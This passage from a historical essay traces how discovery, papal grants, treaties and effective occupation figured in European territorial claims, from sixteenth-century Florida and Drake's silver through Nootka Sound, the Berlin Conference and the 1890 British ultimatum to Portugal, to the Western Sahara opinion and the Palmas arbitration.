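Catherine de' Medici, the French queen mother, protested that Breton sailors had discovered the land long before. Philip answered that it was his and that the men had been pirates and heretics. Catherine did not go to war. Her kingdom had just come out of one religious civil war and was about to enter another, and many at court opposed the victims' side. A private French expedition took revenge on the Spanish garrison in 1568 and then left. Fort Caroline stood at about 30°N, well north of the tropic, so if the oral agreement required both conditions, it did not cover the fort.

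Spain's claim to Florida held until 1763 because of Menéndez's soldiers and the town he left behind. Spain had explored that coast for half a century before 1565 without settling it, and its claim had not stopped the French from starting a colony there.

### What Elizabeth's government told Mendoza

In September 1580 Francis Drake returned from his voyage round the world with a cargo of silver, much of it taken from Spanish ships on the Pacific coast. Bernardino de Mendoza, the Spanish ambassador in London, demanded it back. The historian William Camden recorded the reply in his Latin annals of Elizabeth's reign. Abraham Darcie's English version, made from a French translation, appeared in 1625 as *The True and Royal History of the famous Empress Elizabeth*.

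The reply starts by blaming Spain for bringing its losses on itself by shutting English merchants out of the Indies, contrary to the law of nations. It says that Drake was ready to answer charges in court, and that Elizabeth was holding the treasure but had already spent more than its value fighting rebels whom Spain had stirred up in Ireland and England.

Elizabeth did not accept that the pope had any authority over princes who owed him no obedience, or any power to give Spain possession of the New World. In her view, Spaniards did not become owners by landing here and there, building "small cottages" and naming a cape. Prescription, or gaining a right through long use, required actual possession: "Prescription without possession, is of no validity". Other rulers could therefore trade in those regions and found colonies wherever Spain's subjects did not live. The sea, like the air, was common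 to everyone.

Elizabeth may never have said any of this in person. Camden published his account 35 years later and wrote only that Mendoza received an answer. Mendoza wrote in his letters of October 1580 that the queen had not given him an audience (British History Online, *Calendar of State Papers, Spain (Simancas), Volume 3, 1580-1586*). The answer may have come later or through her ministers, and Camden may have edited it. It does match her government's policy, since Elizabeth licensed Humphrey Gilbert in 1578 and Walter Raleigh in 1584 to settle lands that no Christian ruler actually possessed.

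Spain answered that all of the Indies belonged to it by papal gift, discovery and conquest, and that it did not need to garrison every part of them. It also argued that any king may close his ports to foreigners, and that Drake had robbed Spanish subjects in peacetime. These last two arguments were strong and did not depend on the pope. "Small cottages" fairly described Spain's presence in much of North America, but plainly did not describe Lima or Mexico City, and Drake had committed his robberies along a coast that Spain governed. Elizabeth's principle would justify a colony in Virginia much better than it justified keeping Drake's silver. She returned some of the silver through an agent who, according to Camden, spent it on Spain's war in Flanders instead of repaying the owners.

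The English applied a looser standard to their own discoveries. Gilbert landed in Newfoundland in August 1583 and took possession of it in front of the crews of an international fishing fleet. He left after about two weeks and drowned on the way home. The following year, the geographer Richard Hakluyt based England's right to North America partly on Cabot's voyage 87 years earlier. English governments later used the same argument against the Dutch on the Hudson, who stayed until English warships arrived in 1664.

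When England and Spain made peace in 1604, their negotiators repeated the argument of 1559. Spain wanted James I to ban English voyages to the Indies, but the English would agree to stay away only from places that Spain occupied. This treaty left the question open too.

### Grotius and the Dutch

The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius made the most systematic case against the Iberian claims, and he made it for the Dutch East India Company. In 1603 a captain working for one of the company's predecessors captured the *Santa Catarina*, a rich Portuguese ship, near Singapore. The company asked Grotius, then a young man, to defend the capture. In 1609 he anonymously published one chapter of the resulting treatise as *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea"). The Dutch were then negotiating a truce with Spain, which wanted them out of the East Indies. Spain and Portugal still shared a king, so an argument against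 Portuguese rights was useful against Spain as well.

Grotius first argued that the Portuguese did not own the countries they traded with. They could not claim to have discovered Java, Ceylon or the Moluccas, which had their own kings and laws and had received foreign merchants for centuries. He also argued that discovery meant taking possession of a thing, not just seeing it. On the papal division, he borrowed from Vitoria and added that if Spain and Portugal had chosen Alexander VI to arbitrate between them, his decision bound only those two.

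He then argued that nobody could own the sea between Europe and Asia, because ownership begins with occupation and a state cannot occupy something that has no boundaries and that it cannot hold. Nor does it need to, since one ship's passage leaves the sea just as useful to the next. Portugal's long use of the route therefore gave it no right to exclude others. He derived the freedom to trade from the law common to all nations.

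Serafim de Freitas, a Portuguese friar who taught at Valladolid in Spain, published the main Iberian reply in 1625. Like Vitoria, he thought the pope's duty to spread the faith allowed him to reserve voyages and trade to the country doing the missionary work. He also thought a state could have something close to possession of a sea route if it opened the route, patrolled it with fleets and turned others back. This second argument is better than it may sound, because it bases the right on continuing control. But by 1625 Portugal had lost that control in the Indian Ocean, where it could no longer turn back Dutch fleets.

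The Dutch also changed their position once they had possessions of their own. The East India Company made contracts with rulers in the Spice Islands that obliged them to sell only to the Dutch, and then kept English merchants away. At conferences in 1613 and 1615 the English quoted *Mare Liberum* to a Dutch delegation that included Grotius. He answered that the islanders had bound themselves by agreement, which was different from being bound by a pope.

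### Spain gives way on paper

In the same years, the English and French began founding lasting settlements, at Jamestown in 1607 and Quebec in 1608. Spain's ambassador in London repeatedly urged Philip III to wipe out Jamestown while it was weak. But Spain had only just made peace with England, and the king's advisers expected the colony to collapse on its own, which it nearly did. Spain sent a ship to look at the colony in 1611 but never sent a fleet to attack it.

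Spain still used force in the Caribbean, with less effect than in Florida. In 1629 a large Spanish fleet expelled the English and French settlers from St Kitts and Nevis, but it left no garrison and the settlers soon came back. In 1641, while England and Spain were at peace in Europe, a Spanish force captured the English colony on Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua. Spain garrisoned the island and kept the English out for a generation.

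Spain made its first concessions to the Dutch. In the truce of 1609 it tacitly let them trade in parts of Asia that it did not hold, without naming the Indies. The Peace of Münster, signed in January 1648, ended the Dutch war of independence and explicitly provided that each side would keep what it possessed in the East and West Indies and stay out of the other's ports and forts there. Philip II had rejected much the same terms when the French proposed them in 1559.

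England waited another 22 years for Spain to recognise its American possessions. In 1655 Oliver Cromwell sent a fleet to take Hispaniola. It failed there but captured Jamaica, which the English kept. In the Treaty of Madrid, signed in July 1670, Spain accepted that the English king would hold for ever, with full sovereignty, all the places in America that he and his subjects then possessed. The treaty did not list these places, but they included Jamaica. In return, the English promised not to trade with Spanish colonies. News of the treaty and compliance with it were both slow, and in January 1671 the Jamaica-based privateer Henry Morgan sacked Panama.

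Because the treaty based title on possession in 1670, small settlements mattered. English colonists had founded Charleston only that spring, on a coast that Spain regarded as part of Florida. An English royal charter of 1665 had extended Carolina south to 29°N, which took in St Augustine, where Spain had kept a garrison for a hundred years. Spain kept St Augustine and England kept Charleston, but neither side's documents settled who owned the land between them.

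The table counts the years from 1494. Its first column gives each country's earliest government-backed voyage to Castile's side of the line. For the Dutch this is the voyage of Olivier van Noort, whose fleet went on to raid the coast of Chile.

| Excluded power | First official voyage | First lasting settlement | Spanish recognition by treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1497 (3 years) | Jamestown, 1607 (113 years) | Madrid, 1670 (176 years) |
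| France | 1524 (30 years) | Quebec, 1608 (114 years) | Ryswick, 1697 (203 years) |
| Dutch Republic | 1599 (105 years) | Fort Orange, now Albany, 1624 (130 years) | Münster, 1648 (154 years) |

The date of Spain's recognition is least certain for France. Historians usually treat the Treaty of Ryswick (1697) as Spain's acceptance of the French colony in western Hispaniola, but the treaty does not name the colony.

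The 110-year gap between the first voyage and the first lasting settlement is weak evidence that the papal grant and the treaty kept rivals out, because the excluded powers spent much of that time trying to get in or busy with something else. Texas A&M International University lists failed French settlements in Canada, Brazil and Florida. Spain destroyed the colony in Florida and Portugal the one in Brazil, while the Canadian one failed without Iberian interference. The university also notes that exploration was low among the French crown's priorities, behind its rivalry with the Habsburgs, and that the Wars of Religion weakened France from 1562 to 1598. The coasts that were still open had no silver, and Europeans had not yet learned how to live on them.

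The excluded powers stayed out of Mexico and Peru, the places they wanted most, for longer than anywhere else. Spain had cities, soldiers and large tax revenues there.

### Nootka Sound

Spain's largest remaining claim was to the Pacific coast of America, as far north as Alaska. The claim went back to the bulls of 1493 and to Balboa, who waded into the Pacific in 1513 and claimed it with all its shores. Spanish expeditions explored the northern coast in the 1770s and set up crosses there. But in 1789 Spain had no settlement north of San Francisco.

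British interest followed James Cook's 1778 visit to Nootka Sound, on what is now Vancouver Island, where his crew bought sea otter furs that later sold in China for very high prices. In 1788 the British trader John Meares put up a building there, on land he said he had bought from Maquinna, the leading chief of the Mowachaht people. In May 1789 a Spanish naval officer, Esteban José Martínez, arrived to prevent a Russian settlement. He built a small fort, took formal possession and during the summer seized several British ships, sending some to Mexico with their crews as prisoners. When Callicum, a chief allied to Maquinna, protested, the Spanish shot him.

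Early in 1790 the Spanish government told London about one of the seizures and asked Britain to keep its subjects off the coast. The British government replied that it would not discuss rights until Spain had made amends. In late April Meares reached London with an inflated account of his losses. The cabinet decided to mobilise, the navy began forcing sailors into service, and Parliament voted a million pounds. Britain argued, as Elizabeth had in 1580, that its subjects could trade and settle wherever no other European nation was established.

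Spain mobilised too, but it could not hope to match the British navy without France, whose king had promised his support in a treaty of 1761. Louis XVI ordered fourteen ships of the line made ready. The National Assembly, in the first year of the Revolution, responded by debating whether the king had the right to take France to war, and in May it decided that he needed its consent. In August it voted for a much larger fleet but wanted a new treaty with Spain limited to defence. In September the sailors at Brest mutinied. The Spanish chief minister, Floridablanca, concluded that no useful help was coming.

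Spain signed a convention with Britain on 28 October 1790, agreeing to restore the land and buildings taken from British subjects at Nootka and to pay compensation. Subjects of both countries could sail and fish in the Pacific and land on its coasts to trade or settle in places "not already occupied". North of the existing Spanish settlements, each side would have access to any settlement the other founded. To prevent smuggling, British ships had to stay at least ten leagues from coasts Spain occupied. In South America, neither side would make new settlements south of those Spain already had, though fishermen could put up temporary huts.

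On this evidence, the claim of 1493 counted for very little against Britain in 1790. Spain signed when it did because of the British navy, and with a willing French ally it might well have kept its exclusive claim for some years longer. But Britain also accepted a closed zone around every coast where Spaniards actually lived, a concession that British naval power alone does not explain.

Spain and Britain disagreed about which land was to be restored. In 1792 George Vancouver and Juan Francisco de la Bodega y Quadra met at Nootka for the handover. Bodega had asked witnesses what Meares had owned, and he offered the small plot where the building had stood. Vancouver thought he was to receive the whole sound. They became friends, named the island after both of them and referred the dispute to their governments. Spain paid 210,000 dollars for the ships in 1793, and in 1794 the two governments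 agreed that neither would keep a permanent base at Nootka. Their officers raised and lowered the British flag there in March 1795 and sailed away, leaving the harbour to Maquinna's people.

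## The Berlin Conference and the partition of Africa, 1884 to 1891

Portugal still had claims like those Spain gave up at Nootka. The navigator Diogo Cão had reached the mouth of the Congo in the early 1480s and put up a stone pillar there. Four centuries later, Portugal claimed the coast on both sides of the river but did not govern it. In February 1884 Britain agreed to recognise the claim between 5°12′ and 8° south, in return for low tariffs and a joint commission to regulate shipping on the river. Swanepoel (2025), in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884*, attributes the British decision to fear of French trade policy, since Britain had no territorial ambitions there.

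Both governments knew that the agreement would be useless unless other powers accepted it. France and Germany refused, British merchants campaigned against it, and by the middle of June it had failed. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the French premier, Jules Ferry, then arranged a conference on the Congo and related questions. Thirteen European states, counting the Ottoman Empire, and the United States met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885.

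### What the conference decided

European states drew most of the lines through Africa's interior after the Berlin Conference, where delegates had agreed not to fix precise boundaries. The agenda covered free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities for new occupations on the African coast. European states had already claimed most of that coast. Many people still believe that the powers divided Africa among themselves at Berlin, and Swanepoel finds this belief in a popular history of the Congo and in a statement by Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president.

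The Congo is the main exception, and the powers settled it outside the formal sessions. King Leopold II of Belgium, acting for himself and not for his country, controlled the Association internationale du Congo, which had a chain of stations along the river. His agent, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, claimed that it held treaties with more than 450 chiefs. The Association had no seat at the conference, and some governments doubted that a private body could be sovereign. Still, by the end of February 1885 nearly every state taking part had signed an agreement recognising it. The agreements with France and Portugal also fixed frontiers. Portugal lost the north bank of the river mouth but kept the south bank and Cabinda, a small coastal territory further north that is still a detached part of Angola.

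Leopold's Congo is probably the best African example of a paper claim that held. It covered more than two million square kilometres, most of which his agents had never seen. The other powers accepted it partly because he promised free trade and partly because each of them preferred him to its rivals. He had also promised France first refusal if the Association gave up its territory, so the other powers had a reason to keep the Association going.

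Leopold broke his promise about trade. The conference's treaty, the General Act, banned monopolies and import duties in the Congo basin. In 1891 his government took ownership of all "vacant" land, with its ivory and rubber, and threatened to prosecute traders who bought these from Africans for handling stolen goods. It also forced Africans to work for it, with notorious brutality. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, argues that the Act's rules pushed the colony in this direction, because a government that could not tax trade had to pay for police, courts and transport another way. This accounts for Leopold's shortage of money around 1890 but does not explain why the forced labour continued once rubber had made the colony very profitable.

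### Articles 34 and 35

Only two of the 38 articles in the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* ("The World and Japan" Database) set rules for acquiring land. Article 34 requires a state that takes land on the African coast outside its present possessions, or assumes a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories, so that any of them with a competing claim has a chance to assert it. Article 35 obliges the signatories to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupy "to protect existing rights" and, where they have agreed on it, freedom of trade and transit.

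If Germany had occupied an unclaimed African bay in 1886, it would have had to notify the other signatories and provide something like a magistrate and a few policemen. The two articles would not have applied fifty miles inland, or on any coast it held before the Act. If Germany had instead declared a protectorate over the bay, promising the local ruler protection and taking charge of his foreign relations, it would only have had to send the notice. The Act set no penalty for ignoring either duty.

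The German government had wanted a stricter rule. Its draft of Article 35 would have obliged states to maintain a jurisdiction able to keep the peace in both the territory they occupied and the territory they took under their protection. Britain resisted because its consuls in most of its new protectorates had authority over British subjects but did not govern the inhabitants, and British officials did not want to pay for anything more. They argued that a protectorate, unlike an annexation, left the country to its own people. Historians often describe the exemption Britain won for protectorates as a diplomatic triumph. According to Swanepoel, Bismarck did not insist on clear criteria because he had come to see German and British interests as complementary.

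The American delegate, John Kasson, proposed that the powers recognise an occupation only if the inhabitants had freely consented to it, except where they had provoked an attack on them. The conference recorded his statement but hardly discussed it. Kasson may have meant it to help Leopold, whose case for sovereignty depended on treaties with chiefs.

Article 34 could still affect an outsider's rights. A government that has received formal notice of a claim cannot easily say later that it did not know, so its silence looks more like acquiescence. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told the House of Commons in June 1888 that Britain and several other powers had sent notifications and that he knew of no objections. But there was not much unclaimed coast left, and the practice soon died out.

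### How Berlin became a general rule

Legal textbooks made these articles seem much more important. Craven, in *The Invention of a Tradition*, traces part of that reputation to John Westlake, a Cambridge professor who published *Chapters on the Principles of International Law* in 1894. Westlake admitted that the Berlin rules covered only the African coast, but he thought they showed the form that the law on acquiring new territory had taken, and that few people doubted they applied generally. Other writers of the time also discussed the Act as part of the general law of territory. An agreement about notices and coastal policing thus came to be treated as evidence that title everywhere depended on effective occupation.

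Craven points out that the delegates hardly mentioned *terra nullius* and barely discussed whether African rulers were sovereign. Lawyers supplied the legal theory afterwards and did not agree on it. When the Institut de Droit International, an association of leading international lawyers, considered the Act, the German jurist Ferdinand von Martitz drafted a declaration that all land outside the international legal community counted as *territorium nullius*, inhabited or not. His colleagues rejected it unanimously, for several reasons, and could not agree on a replacement. The arbitrators in the Palmas and Clipperton cases later cited the Act mainly to explain that it did not apply. Robert Jennings's influential 1963 book on the acquisition of territory gave the Act a single footnote.

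Other scholars think Berlin mattered a great deal. The legal historian Antony Anghie argues that the conference made Africa into a "conceptual *terra nullius*" and justified colonial rule. On this view, the conference created the framework for partition even though it did not itself divide the continent. Historians such as Sybil Crowe and Thomas Pakenham disagree. Pakenham thinks that none of the 38 clauses had any real force, and that the scramble for Africa caused the conference rather than the other way round.

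The dates support Pakenham on causes, since Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884, months before the conference met. Anghie has a better case on who was entitled to object. Article 34 required a state taking African land to inform the other signatories, but not the people who lived there. Even Zanzibar, which the main European powers acknowledged as a sovereign state, was not invited to Berlin. It later joined the Act with a reservation rejecting free trade. Britain then made it a protectorate and in 1892 withdrew the reservation on Zanzibar's behalf.

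Swanepoel endorses the harsher verdict that effective occupation never decided a colonial boundary in Africa and at most gave the partition a false appearance of legality. Portugal's dispute with Britain over the land between Angola and Mozambique is a good test of that verdict, because Britain openly relied on effective occupation.

### Portugal's claim and the ultimatum of 1890

Portugal wanted a belt of territory from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, covering most of modern Zimbabwe and large parts of Zambia and Malawi, and printed it in pink on its maps. It based the claim on centuries of exploration, old forts and missions south of the Zambezi, and a treaty of 1629 in which the ruler of Mutapa, a Shona kingdom, declared himself a vassal of the Portuguese crown. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Portugal fully controlled only a few coastal towns in Angola and Mozambique. It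 had expanded somewhat since then but did not govern most of the belt.

In 1886 France and Germany each signed an agreement accepting that Portugal could extend its influence across the belt, subject to rights that other powers had already acquired. Two major signatories of the General Act had now recognised the claim, but Britain had not.

In August 1887 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister and foreign secretary, protested to the Portuguese government that all parties to the Berlin Act had accepted in principle that only real occupation could support a claim to sovereignty in Africa. This went well beyond the text of the Act, which deals with coasts, because the disputed land was hundreds of miles inland. Britain's position was also surprising, since two years earlier its delegates had resisted a rule that would have obliged it to govern its own protectorates. In 1889 Portugal offered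 to give up the link between the two oceans if Britain recognised the rest of its claims, but Britain refused.

Britain's own presence in the region was uneven. Scottish missionaries and traders had settled in the highlands around the River Shire, in what is now southern Malawi, in the 1870s, and the acting British consul declared a protectorate there in September 1889. South of the Zambezi, Britain relied on an 1888 agreement in which Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, promised not to deal with other foreign powers without British consent. The British considered Mashonaland part of his kingdom, although many Shona communities there did not accept his rule. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company received a royal charter for this region in October 1889, but its settlers did not reach Mashonaland until 1890.

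Portugal responded by trying to occupy the land. Alexandre Serpa Pinto, an army officer and explorer, led an expedition up the Shire, and on 8 November 1889 his force defeated the Makololo, whom Britain regarded as under its protection. Britain demanded that Portugal promise its troops would not interfere with the British settlements, the Makololo, Lobengula's lands or any other country that Britain had declared under its protection. The last condition would have covered places where Britain had done nothing except make the declaration.

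The Gazette, the British government's official journal, printed some of the final exchanges. Portugal told the British minister in Lisbon, George Petre, that it had sent strict orders to Mozambique and that Serpa Pinto's troops had long since left for Inhambane, on the coast. On 10 January 1890 Salisbury replied that this was not enough, because a British vice-consul, citing Serpa Pinto himself, had reported on 4 January that the expedition still occupied the Shire. On 11 January Petre presented a memorandum demanding that Portugal telegraph orders for all its forces to leave the Shire, the Makololo country and Mashonaland. He would leave Lisbon with his staff unless he received a satisfactory answer that afternoon, and a ship was waiting for him at Vigo, in Spain. The next morning he reported that Portugal had decided to yield.

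The naval threat was real, although the details are less certain. According to *Mapa Cor-de-Rosa / Rose Map / The Pink Map*, a web page that reads like journalism of the period, Britain had gathered more than enough ships to seize ports such as St Vincent in the Cape Verde Islands and Lourenço Marques, now Maputo. Portugal could not have defended them.

Britain's legal argument fits its conduct badly. In 1887 it objected that Portugal did not occupy the interior. In January 1890 it threatened to break off relations because Portuguese troops were occupying part of the interior and would not leave. Britain would have answered that its own protectorate came first, but this was less than four months old, and Britain had only a consul and some settlers there. Neither country governed any part of Mashonaland.

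Britain also ignored a part of the General Act that applied more directly than Article 35. Article 12 bound the signatories to seek mediation before going to war over land in the free-trade zone, and left them free to choose arbitration. The zone's boundary runs up the Zambezi to a point five miles above its junction with the Shire and then along the watershed of Lake Nyasa, which appears to put the Shire valley inside the zone. When Portugal gave way, it reserved its right to mediation or arbitration under Article 12, but Salisbury did not agree to either.

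A legal memorandum on FromThePage, a website for transcribing archival documents, concludes that neither Britain nor Portugal seems to have used the Berlin rules to test its claims. That overlooks Salisbury's protest of 1887 but fairly describes how the dispute ended. No court or mediator compared the evidence, and the Portuguese government had a few hours to answer Britain's ultimatum.

The ultimatum caused fury in Portugal, and the government fell within days. The two countries signed a treaty in August 1890, but the Portuguese parliament refused to ratify it. Meanwhile Rhodes's settlers founded Fort Salisbury, now Harare, and his company's police pushed into Manica, on the eastern edge of the plateau. The police arrested Portuguese officers there and in May 1891 beat a Portuguese force near Macequece.

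The final treaty, signed in June 1891, gave Britain most of what it wanted. The Shire highlands, Mashonaland and the land to the west became British, and Portugal lost its route across the continent. But Portugal kept its old towns on the Zambezi and the coast at Beira, which Rhodes badly wanted. It even kept Macequece, and in the Zambezi valley it received more land than the failed treaty had offered.

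Naval power decided whether the pink map would survive and when the dispute would end. Occupation seems to have had more influence on the details of the settlement, as it had at Nootka, since Portugal generally kept the places where it had long had garrisons or towns. Salisbury also did not want to bring down the Portuguese monarchy, so some of Portugal's gains may have been a concession to keep its king on the throne. Portugal's agreements with France and Germany did not help it against Britain, which had not signed them, and neither country was willing to fight Britain over the Shire.

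### Lines on the map that lasted

Despite Portugal's failure, a claim without occupation could still matter in Africa, where several borders began as lines between spheres of influence. A sphere of influence is an area that one power promises another not to enter, without either of them governing it.

On 1 November 1886 Britain and Germany agreed on a line running inland from the East African coast. It passed north of Mount Kilimanjaro and met the eastern shore of Lake Victoria at one degree south. Germany agreed not to interfere north of the line, and Britain agreed not to interfere south of it. Neither country governed the interior. Germany's main evidence for its claim was treaties that the adventurer Carl Peters had collected on a journey of a few weeks in late 1884. In July 1890 the two governments extended the line across the lake and westward along the same parallel.

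| Agreement | Line | Start of formal British rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1886 | Indian Ocean to Lake Victoria | 1895 | Border of Kenya and Tanzania, with small changes |
| Britain and Germany, 1890 | Along 1° south, west of Lake Victoria | 1894 | Border of Uganda and Tanzania |
| Britain and France, 1890 | Say, on the Niger, to Barruwa, on Lake Chad | 1900 | Redrawn several times by 1906, now roughly the border of Niger and Nigeria |

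The lines drawn in these cases held because the powers that could have contested them had agreed to them. In 1886, only a few states had the ships, money and motive to take land in East Africa. Britain and Germany agreed to divide the region, and the sultan of Zanzibar, who claimed much of the interior, gave way under pressure from both. Spain and Portugal, by contrast, made the Treaty of Tordesillas without the other countries that might later send fleets.

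Later events also helped the spheres of influence last. Within about fifteen years Britain and Germany had put officials and troops on their own sides of the East African line. After the First World War Britain governed both sides, so nobody had much reason to move it. In 1964 the member states of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the borders they had inherited at independence. The border's survival is therefore weak evidence that a promise made in 1886 could have lasted for long on its own.

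Powers were less willing to accept lines they had not agreed to. In May 1894 Leopold leased Britain a strip of the Congo running beside German East Africa. A minister told the Commons that Germany argued the lease needed its consent (Hansard), and Britain and Leopold dropped it within weeks. Britain's sphere on the upper Nile rested on agreements with Germany, Italy and Leopold, but France had accepted none of them. In July 1898 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand arrived at Fashoda, in modern South Sudan, with a small force and raised the French flag. Britain sent General Kitchener up the river with gunboats and many more men, and both countries prepared for war. France withdrew Marchand in November and accepted British control of the Nile valley the following March.

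Marchand had the better claim by occupation for the few weeks he was alone at Fashoda. France gave way because it could not win a naval war, and it would have been just as weak at sea if Britain had signed no agreements about the Nile.

### The people who already governed these lands

African states and communities already occupied and governed the territory that the powers were dividing. The Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria, had provincial emirs, courts and taxes. Buganda, on Lake Victoria, had a king and a hierarchy of appointed chiefs. Lobengula's kingdom had an army that Rhodes's company took seriously. Smaller communities had their own chiefs, councils and rules about land. If effective occupation had been the test for everyone, most of the land would have belonged to these states and communities, but European governments applied the test only to one another.

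They nevertheless needed African rulers to sign treaties. *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)* (Van der Linden, 2017) describes treaties of cession and protection as the main instruments by which Europeans acquired sovereignty and land during the scramble. In a treaty of cession, a ruler handed over territory. Treaties of protection were more ambiguous. A British draft for the Niger delta, which Craven summarises, offered the queen's "gracious favour and protection". In return, the ruler promised to make no agreements with foreign powers and to let consuls try cases involving British subjects. The draft did not mention sovereignty. Shortly before the Berlin Conference, Percy Anderson, a senior Foreign Office official, was still asking his colleagues how Britain should interpret such treaties.

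Urhobo Digital Library Museum's *Colonial History* notes that officials in England wrote the Niger Delta treaties in English and that British agents interpreted them to the chiefs. But Jaja, king of the trading state of Opobo, asked exactly what "protection" meant. The British consul assured him in writing in July 1884 that the queen did not want his country or his markets. Jaja then refused to sign until the consul removed the clause on free trade. In 1887, after Jaja had kept British merchants out of the inland markets, another consul invited him to a meeting, promised he would be free to leave, and then deported him.

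A treaty like Jaja's had two uses. Britain could use it against France or Germany to show that the ruler had chosen Britain, and colonial officials could later treat it as his submission. These uses are hard to reconcile in law, because a ruler without sovereignty had none to give away, and a ruler with sovereignty kept whatever he had not signed over. Westlake saw this difficulty and argued that "uncivilised tribes" had no sovereignty to transfer, so their treaties were at most a preliminary to title by effective occupation. He thought African consent was good evidence of humane treatment and nothing more. Other lawyers, including the Belgian Ernest Nys, insisted that a valid title required the free consent of the native authority. Nys was also defending Leopold, so he needed Leopold's Congo treaties to be valid.

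Van der Linden examines treaties in British Nigeria, French Equatorial Africa and German Cameroon, and asks whether the colonisers systematically broke them. If they did, Africans have a complaint under the international law of the time as well as today's.

Ethiopia had the power to enforce its own reading of a treaty with a European state. In May 1889 Menelik, who soon became emperor, signed a treaty with Italy at Wuchale. The Italian text obliged him to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. In October Italy notified the other powers of a protectorate over Ethiopia under Article 34, and most of them raised no objection. In 1891 Britain signed agreements that put nearly all of Ethiopia in Italy's sphere. Menelik rejected the protectorate, imported modern rifles and in March 1896 destroyed an Italian army at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's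 independence that October. The European powers had made the claim look settled without the agreement of Ethiopia, the state best placed to contest it.

### What the International Court said in 1975

The Western Sahara case arose when Spain was preparing to leave the territory and both Morocco and Mauritania claimed it. In December 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court whether the land had been *terra nullius* when Spain colonised it and, if not, what legal ties it had with Morocco and with the Mauritanian entity, the Court's name for the communities from which Mauritania later emerged. The Court declined to treat the land of organised peoples as *terra nullius*.

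The Court took 1884 as the start of Spanish colonisation and judged the first question by the law of that period. The inhabitants were largely nomads, but they lived in tribes under chiefs who were competent to represent them. In December 1884, during the Berlin Conference's Christmas break, Spain had proclaimed a protectorate over the Río de Oro on the basis of agreements with local chiefs, and it had not claimed to be taking ownerless land. The judges unanimously held that the territory had not been *terra nullius*. Judge Hardy Dillard wrote in a separate opinion that "you do not protect a *terra nullius*". The Court also found that European states had generally acquired inhabited land of this kind through agreements with its rulers, which gave a title derived from the rulers instead of an original title by occupation.

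On the second question, the Court found ties of allegiance between the sultan of Morocco and some of the tribes, and certain rights over land that linked the territory to the Mauritanian entity. It did not find that either had been sovereign there, so these ties did not prevent the inhabitants from deciding their own future. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment does, and within weeks of this one Morocco sent about 350,000 civilians towards the border. Morocco has controlled most of Western Sahara since the war that followed.

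The ruling on *terra nullius* removed a legal argument that colonisers might have used, but it did not make the treaties fair or invalidate the partition. Under it, Spain's agreements with the chiefs could count as a source of title. The Court went further in 2002, in a case between Cameroon and Nigeria. Nigeria argued that the Bakassi peninsula belonged to the kings and chiefs of Old Calabar, who had only accepted British protection in 1884, so Britain had no right to give it to Germany in 1913. The Court held that such a treaty was not a treaty with a state and that Britain had been entitled to fix the boundary. It awarded Bakassi to Cameroon, which had inherited Germany's side of the line.

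## What courts required: Palmas, Clipperton and Eastern Greenland

Between 1928 and 1933 an arbitrator, a king and an international court each settled a dispute over remote land. In each case both states had agreed in advance to accept a legal ruling, so the judges had to decide from the evidence how much weight an early claim deserved. Lawyers still begin with these three rulings when they explain how a state gets title to territory. Claims that went back to Spanish discovery failed in two of them. But two of the winners had done very little on the disputed land before a rival arrived, so these cases are some of the best evidence that an early claim can bind others.

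### Palmas, which Spain saw and the Dutch taxed

Palmas, also called Miangas, is a small island about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the nearest Dutch islands to the south. In 1898 Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in a treaty whose boundary lines included Palmas. When General Leonard Wood, an American governor in the southern Philippines, visited the island in January 1906, he was surprised to find a Dutch flag flying on the beach and another on the boat that came out to meet him. The two governments argued for nineteen years and then agreed to arbitration, with Max Huber as sole arbitrator. Huber set out both cases at length in his award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928).

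The United States claimed whatever Spain had owned, and it made three main arguments:

- Spain had discovered the island. A Spanish expedition probably saw it in October 1526.
- The Netherlands had recognised Spain's title in the Peace of Münster in 1648.
- Palmas belonged geographically to the Philippines.

The United States added that nothing had happened to end Spain's title, so it did not need to show that Spain had ever exercised authority on Palmas. It needed this argument because Spain apparently never had. The Spanish government searched its archives and found no definite record of any act of authority there. It reported that the island lay within the limits of Alexander VI's bull and of the agreement with Portugal over the Moluccas, and so had belonged to Spain "at least by right".

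The Spanish reply was weak even under the treaties. Palmas is at about 126½°E, west of the line drawn at Zaragoza in 1529 and west of every estimate given earlier for the meridian opposite the Tordesillas line. Both treaties therefore put it on Portugal's side. Huber did not pursue this, because one king ruled both countries by the time the Dutch reached the area. He assumed that Spain had held the original title from discovery.

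The Netherlands based its case on contracts that the Dutch East India Company made from 1677 onwards with princes on Sangi, a larger island to the south. The princes accepted the Company as their overlord and promised to keep other Europeans out, and the Netherlands argued that Palmas belonged to one of these princes' states. When Dutch sailors landed in December 1700, the islanders raised the prince's flag, which was also the Company's. The Company's rules on criminal justice named the island in 1701. By the 1890s each adult man owed a tax of one florin, and in 1896 officials handed over a Dutch coat of arms.

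This is not much for two centuries. The Netherlands had no documents about Palmas from between 1726 and 1825, and the Dutch official who visited in 1895 thought he was the first to go there. Local princes and headmen did much of the governing that Huber credited to the Dutch.

Huber still found the evidence of Dutch authority over Palmas sufficient. He wrote that nobody could expect frequent acts of government on a small, distant island. The display of authority only had to exist in 1898 and to have lasted long enough for a rival to have a reasonable chance of discovering it. He found no record of a protest between 1666 and 1906.

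### Why seeing the island was not enough

Huber's reasoning about discovery has mattered far more than the island. He began with a rule that both sides accepted, that a court should judge an act by the law in force when the act took place. The effect of a sighting in 1526 therefore depended on early sixteenth-century law. He had reservations about whether just seeing land had ever made a state its sovereign, but he assumed for the sake of argument that it had.

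He then added that to keep a right created under the law of an earlier time, a state must also satisfy the law as it develops. By the nineteenth century, international law required occupation to be effective. So even if Spain had become sovereign over Palmas in 1526, discovery alone could not prove that it was still sovereign in 1898.

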